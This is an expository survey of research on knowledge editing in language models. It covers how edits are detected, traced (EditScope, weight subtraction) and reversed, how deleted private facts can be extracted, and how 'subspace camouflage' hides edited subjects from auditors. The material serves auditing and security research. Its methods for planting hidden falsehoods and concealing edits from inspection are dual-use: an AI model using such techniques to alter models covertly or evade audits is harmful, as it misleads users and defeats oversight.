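In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a model's answer came from its original training or from a later edit. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, which, like MEND, trains a network to compute weight changes. They made 1,000 edits for each combination of model, method and benchmark. Because an investigator would not know the original wording of the edit prompts, they tested the edits with reworded prompts and kept only those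 that still worked. For CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, this left 722 ROME edits but only 127 MALMEN edits.

The classifier received the vector at the prompt's last token after the final layer, the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, or both. The probabilities help because editing tends to make a model unusually confident. In GPT-J, ROME and MEND increased confidence the most and MALMEN the least, though MEND also increased it for facts it had not edited. The vectors for edited and unedited facts separated well after ROME edits and less well after MEMIT edits, but a simple linear method could not separate them after MEND or MALMEN edits.

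An investigator doesn't know which facts in a suspect model are edited, so the model provides no labelled examples for training the classifier. The investigator could instead edit a related model, train the classifier on those known edits, and then use it on the suspect model. Youssef and colleagues tested this approach by training the classifier on one model and applying it to another built from the same base model. They report that the classifier needs little training data and maintains its performance in this setting.

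The method still checks only one fact at a time, so someone must already suspect that the Space Needle's location is wrong. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, a later paper by the same four researchers, calls this requirement highly impractical and looks for signs of editing in the weights instead.

### Signs in the edited matrix

A rank-one update adds a multiple of the same vector to each row of the matrix. If most of the multiples have the same sign, most rows move in the same direction and become more alike. This happened in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where more than 80% of the rows moved in the same direction after a ROME edit.

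Youssef and colleagues measured the effect with the average cosine similarity between pairs of rows. In GPT-2 XL, editing raised it from about 0.00009 to an average of between 0.0055 and 0.018, depending on the relation, or roughly 60 to 200 times the original value. In GPT-J it rose from 0.0002 to between 0.0016 and 0.0053. The edited layer stands out from the others in the same model, so an investigator could notice the change without the original matrix.

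The test fails on Llama-3-8B. About half of the rows move one way and half the other, so their average similarity hardly changes.

Another test also works on Llama-3-8B, though less clearly than on GPT-J. It removes the largest components of the matrix's singular value decomposition, where a strong edit is likely to show up, and measures how much the model's text changes. Youssef and colleagues had each model continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens, first with the full matrix and then without its largest 1 to 15 components. An unedited GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, and an edited one produced 2.46. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84.

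The passages are unrelated to the edited fact, so this test doesn't require a list of suspicious facts. But the figures are averages, and someone with a single suspect model would need to know how much scores vary among unedited models before concluding anything from a score of 1.84.

### Reading the new answer with EditScope

EditScope, the main tracing method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, names the edited object from the edited matrix alone. An ordinary prompt would have to mention the Space Needle, which the investigator doesn't know. EditScope instead gives the model the same meaningless input every time and trains the surrounding weights to bring out the answer:

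1. Make many edits to a model, and save each edited matrix together with its edited object, such as "Paris".
2. Add five new tokens to the vocabulary and give them random starting vectors. These five tokens are the input in every case.
3. Put one of the edited matrices into the model and run it on the five tokens. Adjust the other weights in one layer so that the model outputs "Paris", and leave the edited matrix as it is.
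4. Repeat with the other matrices, until the same adjusted weights produce the right object for each of them.
5. Insert the suspect matrix and read the model's output.

Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 edited matrices from 20 CounterFact relations. They tested on 300 more edits from those relations and on 330 edits from 11 relations absent from the training data. For ROME, the table gives results from training the edited layer. For the other methods, which change several layers, they trained the layer just before the edited ones.

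| Editing method | Model | Correct, familiar relations (%) | Correct, unseen relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

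A meaningless input can probably be enough because a ROME edit shifts the output along v\* − Wk\* for any key, and that vector contains the signal for the new answer. Training has to find keys that overlap with the updates and decode the resulting output. Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to how strongly ROME promotes the edited object, and the failure on AlphaEdit to a weaker signal.

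The scores on unseen relations may be somewhat inflated, because different relations can share the same objects. For example, "Tamil" is an edited object both for the official language of a region and for the original language of a film. The results do not separate objects that appeared in training from those that did not. EditScope also does not establish that an edit took place, since it is trained only on edited matrices and would presumably output an object for an unedited one too.

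The training data are a bigger obstacle, because an auditor would need several hundred edits to the same base model, made in the same layer with the same or a similar method. To make them, the auditor would normally need the original matrix, and anyone who has that can subtract it from the suspect one to get the update directly. EditScope would be more useful if the suspect model had also gone through ordinary fine-tuning, because the difference between the matrices would then include many other changes besides the edit. The experiments used standard releases with no such fine-tuning between the original and the edited version.

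Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the relation, using 50 edited matrices per relation, each compressed to 50 numbers. With two relations to choose from, it was right in 92.4% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the model. With 30 relations, it was right in 64.9% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 57.2% for GPT-J and 26.6% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 3.6% for guessing. In a good case, an investigator learns that the edited fact has the relation "located in" and the new object "Paris", but not which landmark it is about.

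### Finding the subject by subtraction

Someone who has the weights from both before and after the edit can find its subject more easily. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to know what private information a developer edited out. The original model still gives that information, but the attacker doesn't know what to ask it. The difference between the two sets of weights narrows down the possible questions.

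For ROME, the attacker starts from the update, Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, and multiplies it by C. The two matrices C⁻¹ and C cancel, because C is symmetric:

ΔW C = Λ k\*ᵀ

Every row of the result is a multiple of k\*, the subject's key. In the two-by-two example from earlier, the edit changed the output for the key (1, 1), and C was [[4, 0], [0, 1]]. The calculation is

[[0, 0], [−0.4, −1.6]] · [[4, 0], [0, 1]] = [[0, 0], [−1.6, −1.6]]

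and the second row is proportional to (1, 1). The attacker now needs a name to go with this vector. Sun and colleagues run the original model on a list of candidate subjects, record each one's key, and compare it with the recovered row by cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. The table shows the scores in the example, and what they would be if the attacker left out the multiplication by C.

| Candidate's key | Score without C | Score with C |
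|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| (4, −1) | 0.00 | 0.51 |

Without C, the attacker would pick the wrong subject, (0, 1), because ROME tilts its update towards directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

The attacker doesn't need the prompt that the developer used. They can put every candidate subject into one generic sentence, such as "The mother tongue of … is", even if the edit concerned a city. This works because a subject's key depends mostly on its name. When Sun and colleagues put the names of ten well-known people into ten different sentences, each person's keys were very similar across all ten.

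With MEMIT, the update covers many facts, and each row of ΔW C is a mixture of all their keys. The attack takes three steps:

1. Take the rank of ΔW as the number of edited facts, N.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to ΔW C. The first N vectors on the right-hand side, v₁ to v_N, span the same space as the N keys.
3. Measure how much of each candidate's key lies in that space, and take the N candidates with the highest scores.

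The score is the length of the key's projection onto the space, divided by the length of the key. It is 1 for a key that lies within the space and 0 for one at right angles to it. The attacker uses the lowest layer that MEMIT edits, where the inputs are still the same in both versions of the model.

AlphaEdit's update contains only the part of each key that remains after its projection, so the attacker applies the same projection to the candidates' keys before comparing them.

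Sun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits and a list of 2,000 candidate subjects. On average, the attack found between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. So although AlphaEdit's edits are almost unreadable with EditScope, the method offers no protection against subtraction. The attack also identified ROME's subjects every time, but each of those results rests on only five edits, one from each of five runs.

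The candidate list must contain the true subjects, but it can be very long. With ten million names, recall fell by at most three percentage points. The attacker also needs C, which is easy to approximate. The attack on MEMIT, which doesn't need the inverse of C, worked about as well with C estimated from 100 text samples as from 100,000.

Sun and colleagues also tried to find the subjects from outputs alone. They gave both versions of the model the same generic sentence about each candidate and looked for the largest changes in the predicted next token. With 10 edits, this method found 70% to 98% of the subjects. With 100 edits, it found 86% to 96% in GPT-J but only 43% to 69% in the two newer models. An edit can shift predictions for many subjects, and in a large batch these side effects are hard to distinguish from the intended changes.

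### From the subject to the old answer

Once the attacker knows the subject, the next step is to find the question. An edit makes the model very sure of its new answer on the edited prompt, and less so on others. Sun and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it is certain of one. They score each candidate prompt by

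(entropy before − entropy after) / entropy after

If the entropy for "The Space Needle is in the city of" falls from 2 to 0.1, the score is 19. If the entropy for a prompt about the tower's architect falls from 3 to 2, the score is 0.5.

With 1,000 candidate prompts and 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the method ranked the true prompt first in 47% to 51% of cases and in the top twenty in 94% to 99%. Most of this accuracy remained without the original model. Choosing the prompts with the lowest entropy in the edited model put the true prompt first in 31% to 37% of cases and in the top twenty in 92% to 99%. On zsRE, whose questions vary more in form, the full method ranked the true prompt first in only 8% to 33% of cases.

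Some failures come from edits that also affect prompts they weren't meant to change. One edit changed the model's answer about where the metal band Anaal Nathrakh formed. The true prompt ranked 17th, below several other prompts about location, including one about the band's headquarters. In a smaller group of failures, the edit made the model less certain on the true prompt, which then ranked near the bottom.

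Finally, the attacker gives the original model the recovered subject and prompt and reads the original object from its output. The table shows the share of original objects recovered after 100 MEMIT edits when the attacker tries the best one, five or twenty prompts for each subject.

| Benchmark | Model | One guess (%) | Five guesses (%) | Twenty guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 35 | 64 | 78 |
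| CounterFact | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 61 | 74 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33 | 64 | 81 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 28 | 47 | 62 |
| zsRE | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7 | 21 | 42 |
| zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25 | 53 | 65 |

An attacker with twenty guesses still has to work out which one is right, and both lists must contain the correct answer. The odds are still worrying for a developer who wants to hide a phone number, especially if the original model is public and copies are still circulating.

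The results can't show whether an edit overwrites a fact, because the old answer comes from the original model. The attack would work equally well if the edited model had lost every link between the Space Needle and Seattle. The next section covers the separate problem of recovering the old answer from the edited model alone.

Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the same method to check whether an update corrects only the facts its developer claims to have corrected.

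### Hiding the subject among decoys

To protect edits, Sun and colleagues propose subspace camouflage, which changes the row of the update so that it points towards unrelated subjects. For ROME, the defender takes a decoy key k_d, adds a multiple of it to the real one, and uses the result in the formula:

k̃ = k\* + α (‖k\*‖ / ‖k_d‖) k_d

ΔW = (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k̃)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̃)ᵀk\*)

The number α sets the strength of the camouflage. The denominator ensures that the matrix still returns v\* for the real key, so the edit should work as before on its own prompt.

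In the running example, if the decoy is the common key (1, 0) and α is chosen so that the defender adds three times this key, then k̃ = (4, 1). The update becomes [[0, 0], [−1, −1]], which is the simpler update that was compared with ROME's earlier. Multiplying it by C now gives a row proportional to (4, 1), so the decoy scores 0.97 and the real subject only 0.86. However, this update disturbs ordinary text more than ROME's does, with a total squared error of 5 instead of 3.2.

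The next table shows the results for 100 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Efficacy here requires the generated answer to match the edited object exactly, which is a stricter test than the usual comparison of probabilities. The rank is the edited subjects' average position in the attacker's list of 2,000. A perfect attack would give 50.5, and random guessing about 1,000. The last column gives the share of questions about the decoy subjects that the model still answers correctly.

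| Method | α | Average rank | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Decoy facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0 | 51 | 95 | 24 | 51 |
| MEMIT | 3 | 206 | 96 | 24 | 43 |
| MEMIT | 5 | 394 | 96 | 23 | 36 |
| MEMIT | 7 | 634 | 91 | 19 | 23 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 51 | 94 | 24 | 52 |
| AlphaEdit | 3 | 235 | 100 | 23 | 42 |
| AlphaEdit | 5 | 399 | 100 | 20 | 22 |
| AlphaEdit | 7 | 614 | 46 | 4 | 13 |

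Sun and colleagues consider α = 5 a good balance because the edits still work and the model keeps most of its general ability. But the decoys are real subjects unrelated to the edit, and the model loses many of its correct answers about them, including more than half with AlphaEdit at α = 5. The usual specificity score barely reflects this loss because it is measured on other subjects.

The protection is also partial, because an average rank of 394 is much better for the attacker than chance. On zsRE, MEMIT's efficacy had fallen to 59% by α = 4, when the average rank was only 176. Single ROME edits were harder to hide. Even at α = 9, the true subject's average rank was 17 on CounterFact and 30 on zsRE, so an attacker who checked a few dozen names would often find it.

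Sun and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the update alone whether the defender used camouflage. In the example, ROME would produce the same update, [[0, 0], [−1, −1]], for a subject with the key (4, 1) and a larger change in output. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't know how the outputs for the edited subjects were supposed to change.

A camouflaged edit is still detectable, because subtracting the original weights from the edited ones still gives a low-rank matrix. The rank shows roughly how many facts the developer changed. The column of a ROME update also keeps its direction, v\* − Wk\*, which encodes the new answer. EditScope might therefore still recover "Paris" from a camouflaged edit, although nobody appears to have tried.

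The defence does work against the attack on outputs described above. At α = 5, the share of subjects found with a generic sentence fell from 66% to 3% on CounterFact, because the decoys' predictions now change too. But the edited model must still give the new answer when asked the right question. An attacker could therefore skip the search for subjects, try all 2,000 names with all 1,000 prompts on both models, and look for pairs where the edited model has become nearly certain of a different answer. That takes two million prompts per model, which is a lot of computation but feasible for models of this size. With ten million names, it would take ten billion prompts per model.

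## Reversing an edit and recovering the old answer

Reversing an edit means changing the edited model so that it gives its original answer again. Anyone who kept the original weights can restore them. Methods such as GRACE store edits outside the original weights, so a developer can delete the edits. Neither approach shows what an edited matrix still contains. Reversing an edit is harder with only the edited model.

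An attempted reversal can also partly succeed, removing the edited object without restoring the original one. For example, if an edit changed the Space Needle's city from Seattle to Paris, the model might answer "Chicago" after the attempt. That may be enough for someone who wants to neutralize a planted falsehood, but only the return of "Seattle" suggests that the model still holds the old fact. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

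### Dropping the largest singular components

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a method that requires no training and no information about the edited fact. It relies on singular value decomposition, in which a strong edit should make up most of the largest rank-one part or the first few. Youssef and colleagues drop the k largest parts of the edited matrix W' and keep the others:

W_reversed = W' − (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

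A two-by-two matrix shows when this works. Let the original matrix be [[2, 0], [0, 1]], which returns (2, 0) for the key (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the key (0, 1). A strong edit adds 9 to the last entry, so it now returns (0, 10) for the key (0, 1). The edited matrix has singular values 10 and 2. Dropping the component with the larger singular value leaves [[2, 0], [0, 0]], which still returns the correct output for the key (1, 0). For the edited key, it returns (0, 0) instead of the edited output (0, 10) or the original output (0, 1).

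If the edit had added only 0.5, the singular values would be 2 and 1.5. Dropping the larger one would then destroy the output for the unrelated key and leave the edit in place.

To measure how much ROME edits stand out, Youssef and colleagues compared the rows of each update with the rows of the edited matrix's largest parts. In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine similarity between the update and the largest part was 0.98, so that part was almost entirely the edit. In GPT-J, it was 0.77 for the largest part and 0.45 for the next one. In Llama-3-8B, it was 0.20 for the largest part and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the next three. The Llama-3-8B values also varied widely, which suggests that the edit's place in the size order changes from fact to fact.

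They then tried to reverse 310 ROME edits from CounterFact, ten for each of 31 relations. The table shows how often the model's next token matched the unedited model's, first with one part dropped and then with the best number dropped, up to 15. The next column shows how often the model still gave the edited object at the best setting. The last column gives the average KL divergence from the unedited model's predictions on the edited prompts, before reversal and with 15 parts dropped.

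| Model | Original token back, one part dropped (%) | Original token back, best setting (%) | Parts dropped at best setting | Edited object remains (%) | KL divergence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 | 6.04, 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 | 11.57, 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 | 10.07, 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 10 | 27.4 | 8.99, 1.53 |

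The reversal results match the pattern in the similarities. One part was enough to reverse most edits to GPT-2 XL, while Llama-3-8B needed many. In GPT-J, the best setting removed nearly every edit, but in about 18% of cases the model then produced a token other than its original one. Reversing r-ROME edits worked about as well.

Removing the largest part of the matrix makes it return zero for the direction v₁, because the v's are at right angles to each other. In GPT-2 XL, v₁ is almost exactly the direction that triggers the edit, so the reversal deletes both the edit and whatever the original matrix returned for that direction. The original token still came back in 87% of cases, so the old output seldom depended on that direction. This fits the earlier finding that an edit can work through directions the original matrix hardly used. The old answer could come from the rest of the matrix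 or from other layers.

Unlike the trained mask described earlier, this method cannot have learned which answers tend to be true, because it involves no training.

### What the reversal scores count

These scores, like the mask's matches in top predictions, measure whether the model behaves as it did before the edit, not whether it produces the original fact. For example, GPT-2 XL originally continued "Last Comic Standing was released on" with "DVD in the US on" instead of naming the television network. It generated the same words after the edit was reversed, which counts as a success even though neither output contains the fact.

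Different answers can also begin with the same token. Llama-3-8B continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets" before the edit and "for the New York Jets" after the reversal. The test counts these as a match because both begin with "for". It can also count equivalent answers as different, as when GPT-2 XL called David Beckham a professional "soccer player" before the edit and a "footballer" after it.

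### Side effects and weaker edits

Dropping the largest parts of a matrix could harm the model's other abilities. To check this, Youssef and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on six language tasks, including MMLU, after ROME edits and again after reversing them with 15 parts dropped. The reversed models did about as well as the edited ones, and their scores varied less from edit to edit.

However, ordinary text does change slightly. In the detection test described earlier, removing parts of an unedited Llama-3-8B sometimes changed how it continued unrelated passages.

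Edits made by other methods are harder to isolate. After MEND edits to GPT-J, dropping the largest part of each edited matrix brought back the original token in 71.0% of cases. With one more part dropped from each matrix, the edited object never appeared, but the original token returned in only 11.0% of cases. For single MEMIT edits, the best recovery rates were 54.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, with 33 parts dropped from each edited matrix, and 74.8% in Mistral-7B, with 54 dropped.

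AlphaEdit restricts its edits to little-used directions, which keeps them mostly out of the largest parts. The best rate was 81% in GPT-2 XL, with 475 of 1,600 parts dropped, and 64% in Llama-3-8B, with 2,162 of 4,096 dropped. The rates were nearly the same after 1,000 edits, whether the researchers made them all at once or in batches of 100.

Llama-3-8B still gave its original next token in 64% of cases after losing the larger half of several matrices, which is surprising. Either the old answers hardly depend on those parts, or common words such as "the" make the measure easy to satisfy. The language tasks were run only after ROME edits, so they do not show how well a model works after losing this much.

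Choosing k is also difficult. Youssef and colleagues report the best k for each model, which they could identify only because they had the original outputs. This matters little for ROME, because the rates level off after about ten parts. For AlphaEdit, the best values ranged from 465 to 2,162, and someone with only the edited model would have no obvious way to choose one.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

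Dropping components reverses all the edits in a matrix, including any that someone wants to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse only selected edits. Their method requires the edited model and a list of the subjects and relations to reverse, but not the original weights or a list of the other edits. In practice, a detection method would have to supply the list of subjects and relations.

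The method works on the largest parts of the edited matrix, 256 in GPT-2 XL and 512 in the other models:

1. It drops all of these parts to make a reference model, in which every edit should be gone.
2. It attaches a gate, a number between 0 and 1, to every entry of the u's and v's in these parts. Multiplying an entry by its gate shrinks it.
3. It rescales each shrunken vector to its original length and puts the parts back into the matrix.
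4. It trains the gates so that the model's predictions on the chosen facts match the reference model's. A penalty discourages any change in the matrix's output at tokens other than the subject's last one.

The training uses reworded versions of the edit prompts. Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to each model and reversed 50 of them at a time. For the reversed facts, the table shows how often the ROME-edited model's next token matched the unedited model's, before and after the reversal. For the kept facts, it shows how often the next token after the reversal still matched the edited model's.

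| Benchmark | Model | Reversed facts, reworded prompts (%) | Reversed facts, original prompts (%) | Kept facts, reworded prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-2 XL | 21 → 96 | 0 → 59 | 74 |
| CounterFact | Mistral-7B | 31 → 84 | 5 → 49 | 90 |
| CounterFact | Llama-3-8B | 28 → 76 | 0 → 46 | 84 |
| zsRE | GPT-2 XL | 6 → 97 | 0 → 71 | 77 |
| zsRE | Mistral-7B | 39 → 95 | 20 → 80 | 93 |
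| zsRE | Llama-3-8B | 3 → 73 | 3 → 56 | 87 |

Jiang and colleagues use the original prompts to test whether the method truly removes an edit, because the gates could have learned to produce the right token only for the wordings used in training. They conclude that the reversal carries over to the original prompts, but on CounterFact about half of the facts in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not return to their original token. The agreement scores don't distinguish facts that kept the edited object from facts that changed to a third answer.

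Results on the reworded prompts can be misleading. When the researchers tested a variant of the method that gated only the v's in Mistral-7B, 74% of the CounterFact facts returned to their original token on the reworded prompts, but only 18% did on the original prompts.

The old output was often recoverable even when the gates did not restore it. In a test with 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, made with a version of ROME adapted for long sequences, the gates restored the original token for 62% of the original CounterFact prompts, while dropping all 256 parts restored it for 92%.

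Jiang and colleagues argue that each edit occupies a small, mostly separate set of entries in the singular vectors, because the kept edits survived even though the training never used them. But without the penalty, agreement on the kept CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL fell from 74% to 23%, about the same as after dropping all the parts. The method is also very flexible, training about two million gates on 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, and the earlier experiments on truthfulness showed that a successful optimization can be poor evidence of where a model stores something.

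A simpler approach is to edit the chosen facts again, using the reference model's predictions as the new targets. Jiang and colleagues did this with AlphaEdit. When they reversed a single ROME edit from CounterFact in GPT-J, re-editing preserved 99% of the other edits, compared with 93% for the gates. The two approaches restored similar shares of the original tokens (77% and 81%). The gates did better when reversing 50 zsRE facts in GPT-2 XL, preserving 77% of the other edits, compared with 47% for re-editing.

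Both approaches depend on the reference model. For CounterFact edits made to GPT-J with MEMIT, the edited model already agreed with the unedited model on 35% of the reworded prompts. Agreement with the unedited model was only 40% for both the reference model and the gates.

### Candidate answers from intermediate layers

Someone can learn the old answer without reversing the edit. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) studied this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, where an attacker tries to extract a fact that a developer has deleted by editing the model. The attacker may produce a limited number of candidate answers, with the limit called the attack budget, and succeeds if the deleted answer is among them. This measure is realistic for something like a phone number, since an attacker can try each candidate in turn.

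One kind of attack requires the weights. It applies the logit lens to intermediate layers and collects the tokens that rank highly there, because an answer may still appear in those layers after an edit has kept it out of the final output. Another kind requires only the model's answers to rephrased versions of the question. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the attacks recovered the deleted answer in up to 38% of cases.

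The researchers also designed defences, including edits that remove the answer from intermediate layers as well as the output. These defences stopped some attacks, but none stopped all of them.

These attacks gave early evidence that an edited model can still produce the old answer internally. But a list of candidates also gives the attacker more chances to be right by luck. If the question asks for a city, a list of prominent American cities may well include Seattle, whether or not the model still stores the Space Needle's location.

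### Edits that decay under fine-tuning

An edit can also disappear without anyone trying to reverse it. In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit and then fine-tuned them on 170,000 commonsense reasoning questions. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with two methods that train fewer parameters. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition to them, and DoRA is a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

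The table shows efficacy for 100 CounterFact edits.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) | After DoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 97 | 83 | 82 | 97 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 100 | 96 | 98 | 19 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 100 | 94 | 97 | 47 |
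| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 100 | 66 | 61 | 48 |

Fine-tuning left edits to GPT-J almost intact, but full fine-tuning undid about half of the edits to Llama-2-7B. AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's, and the difference was often larger after many edits. With 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, LoRA fine-tuning reduced MEMIT's efficacy from 87.0% to 70.2% and AlphaEdit's from 87.4% to 37.9%. Developers therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to remove malicious edits or to preserve useful ones.

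Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the edited layers removed edits effectively but slightly reduced performance on the new task. They write in the abstract that fine-tuning only the other layers harms more edits than full fine-tuning, but in the introduction they write that it helps preserve edits. If the abstract is right, an edit can stop working even though the edited matrices have not changed.

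It is harder to tell whether the old answer returns, because efficacy compares only two objects and the model might give a third. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's score of 19% after full fine-tuning is close to the unedited model's 22.2%, which is consistent with a complete return to the old preferences. Llama-2-7B's scores of 47% and 48% are what one would expect from a model with no preference between the two objects, so fine-tuning may have removed the new answer without restoring the old one.

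This interpretation is tentative, partly because some of the paper's figures look unreliable. Cheng and colleagues report the same efficacy, 21.92%, for AlphaEdit in GPT-2 XL after full fine-tuning with both 1,000 and 10,000 edits. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J on zsRE, they report that efficacy fell from 89.8% to 23.6% after DoRA, but also that the flip ratio, the share of edits that worked before fine-tuning and failed afterwards, was 0%. These results cannot both be correct if they describe the same edits and prompts.

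### Guessing the old answer from the relation

The main objection to all this evidence is that a model may give the old answer without retaining the fact. Once a reversal has weakened the signal for the edited object, the rest of the prompt may be enough to predict the old answer. For example, when the researchers reversed an edit that made Fiat the producer of the Renault 8, Qwen2.5-7B returned to "Renault", which appears in the car's name.

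A model can sometimes guess an answer from the relation alone. GPT-2 XL originally completed "The river Ergolz flows into" with "the Black Sea", and it did so again after an edit was made and reversed. The Ergolz is a Swiss river that flows into the Rhine, and the model would probably guess "the Black Sea" for many rivers. The reversal restored the model's original behaviour, but the model had not known the fact before the edit.

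Other examples are much harder to explain this way, because neither the relation nor the name points clearly to the answer. Llama-3-8B originally wrote that the economist Elinor Ostrom worked in the field of "political economy and public choice", and it wrote the same phrase after the researchers reversed an edit to "ecology". After they reversed an edit to "Jasper", it again wrote that Charles Montague Cooke, Jr. was from "Honolulu, Hawaii".

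Youssef and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how often a guess based on the relation alone would have been right. The main baseline in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* is the edited matrix with nothing dropped, which naturally gives the edited object almost every time. The paper also repeats its tests on facts from YAGO, another public database, with more varied relations such as the founder of a company or the band of a musician. The best reversal rates were 97% in GPT-2 XL, 84% in GPT-J and 73% in Llama-3-8B. These facts should be harder to guess, but the unedited models often couldn't complete them correctly. GPT-2 XL completed "The band of Jeff Tweedy is" with "a band of friends" both before the edit and after its reversal.

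The KL divergence is somewhat better evidence, because it compares the probabilities of all tokens. It fell to 0.01 in GPT-2 XL, so the reversed model's predictions were almost the same as the unedited model's. A general guess based on the relation would probably not match that closely, unless the unedited model was also guessing. The divergence of 1.53 for Qwen2.5-7B is much weaker evidence against guessing.

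A simple baseline would be to give the unedited model the same prompt with other subjects, and count how often its answer matches the original answer for the edited subject. If this happened in a share g of cases and the reversal restored a share r, a rough estimate of how often the model had used information about the specific subject would be

(r − g) / (1 − g)

For example, if g were 40%, GPT-J's 80% would correspond to about 67%, and Qwen2.5-7B's 63% to about 38%. Nobody appears to have measured g for these experiments, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

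That baseline would still not account for clues in the subject's name, as with the Renault 8. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing several hundred towers, assigning each one a city at random, and training a model until it gave the right city for every tower. They could then edit the model to place each tower in a different city, and try to reverse the edits without using the original weights. Neither the relation nor a tower's name would contain a clue to its first city, so a model that returned to the original cities more often than chance would have to be using what it had learned before the edits.

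## What a complete edit would be, and whether one is possible

Whether an edit can be complete depends on what "complete" means. The tests described so far imply four different standards.

| Standard | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The new answer holds in every context | Ask in other wordings and formats, after distracting text, and while someone argues for the old answer |
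| Propagation | The consequences of the new answer hold too | Ask about facts that depend on it, and set tasks that need it without mentioning it |
| Removal | Nobody can extract the old answer or quickly retrain the model to give it | Search the internal states, disturb the weights, and retrain the model on other facts edited by the same method |
| Undetectability | Nothing shows that an edit took place | Check whether a classifier can tell the edited model from one that learned the new fact in ordinary training |

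A model can clearly fail a test of robustness or removal, but it can only pass provisionally, because no test can cover every context or attack. Many edits have no exact test for propagation, because nobody can say what should follow from them.

An edit can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose a developer destroys everything a model has learned about the Space Needle, so that it names a random city when asked where the tower is. The edit achieves removal but not robustness, because the model has no stable new answer. Writing "The Space Needle is in Paris" into the prompt lets the model work out many consequences, but its weights still hold "Seattle" and anyone who reads the prompt can see the change.

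In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, on documents claiming that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one answer, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F. The new temperature held up through the model's reasoning, but training had clearly not erased the old one.

### What different uses need

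A developer who updates a fact needs robustness and propagation. Removing the old fact would often do harm, because a model updated with a new prime minister should still be able to name the previous one. The edit doesn't need to be undetectable, since the developer has no reason to hide it.

When a developer deletes a phone number from a model, removal matters most. The new answer can be a refusal, which implies hardly anything about other facts. Traces of the edit still matter somewhat, because an attacker can use them to identify whose record the developer edited.

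Easily detected edits help an auditor who searches a downloaded model for planted falsehoods, but researchers who plant facts to test auditing methods need edits that are hard to detect. Slocum and colleagues warn that such tests become artificially easy if a model brings up the planted fact too readily.

### The argument against a complete rank-one edit

The case against ROME has three premises:

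1. A model can recall a fact along several paths.
2. ROME changes one matrix, and shifts its output along one direction.
3. Paths that avoid this matrix keep the old fact.

If all three hold, the old fact survives the edit.

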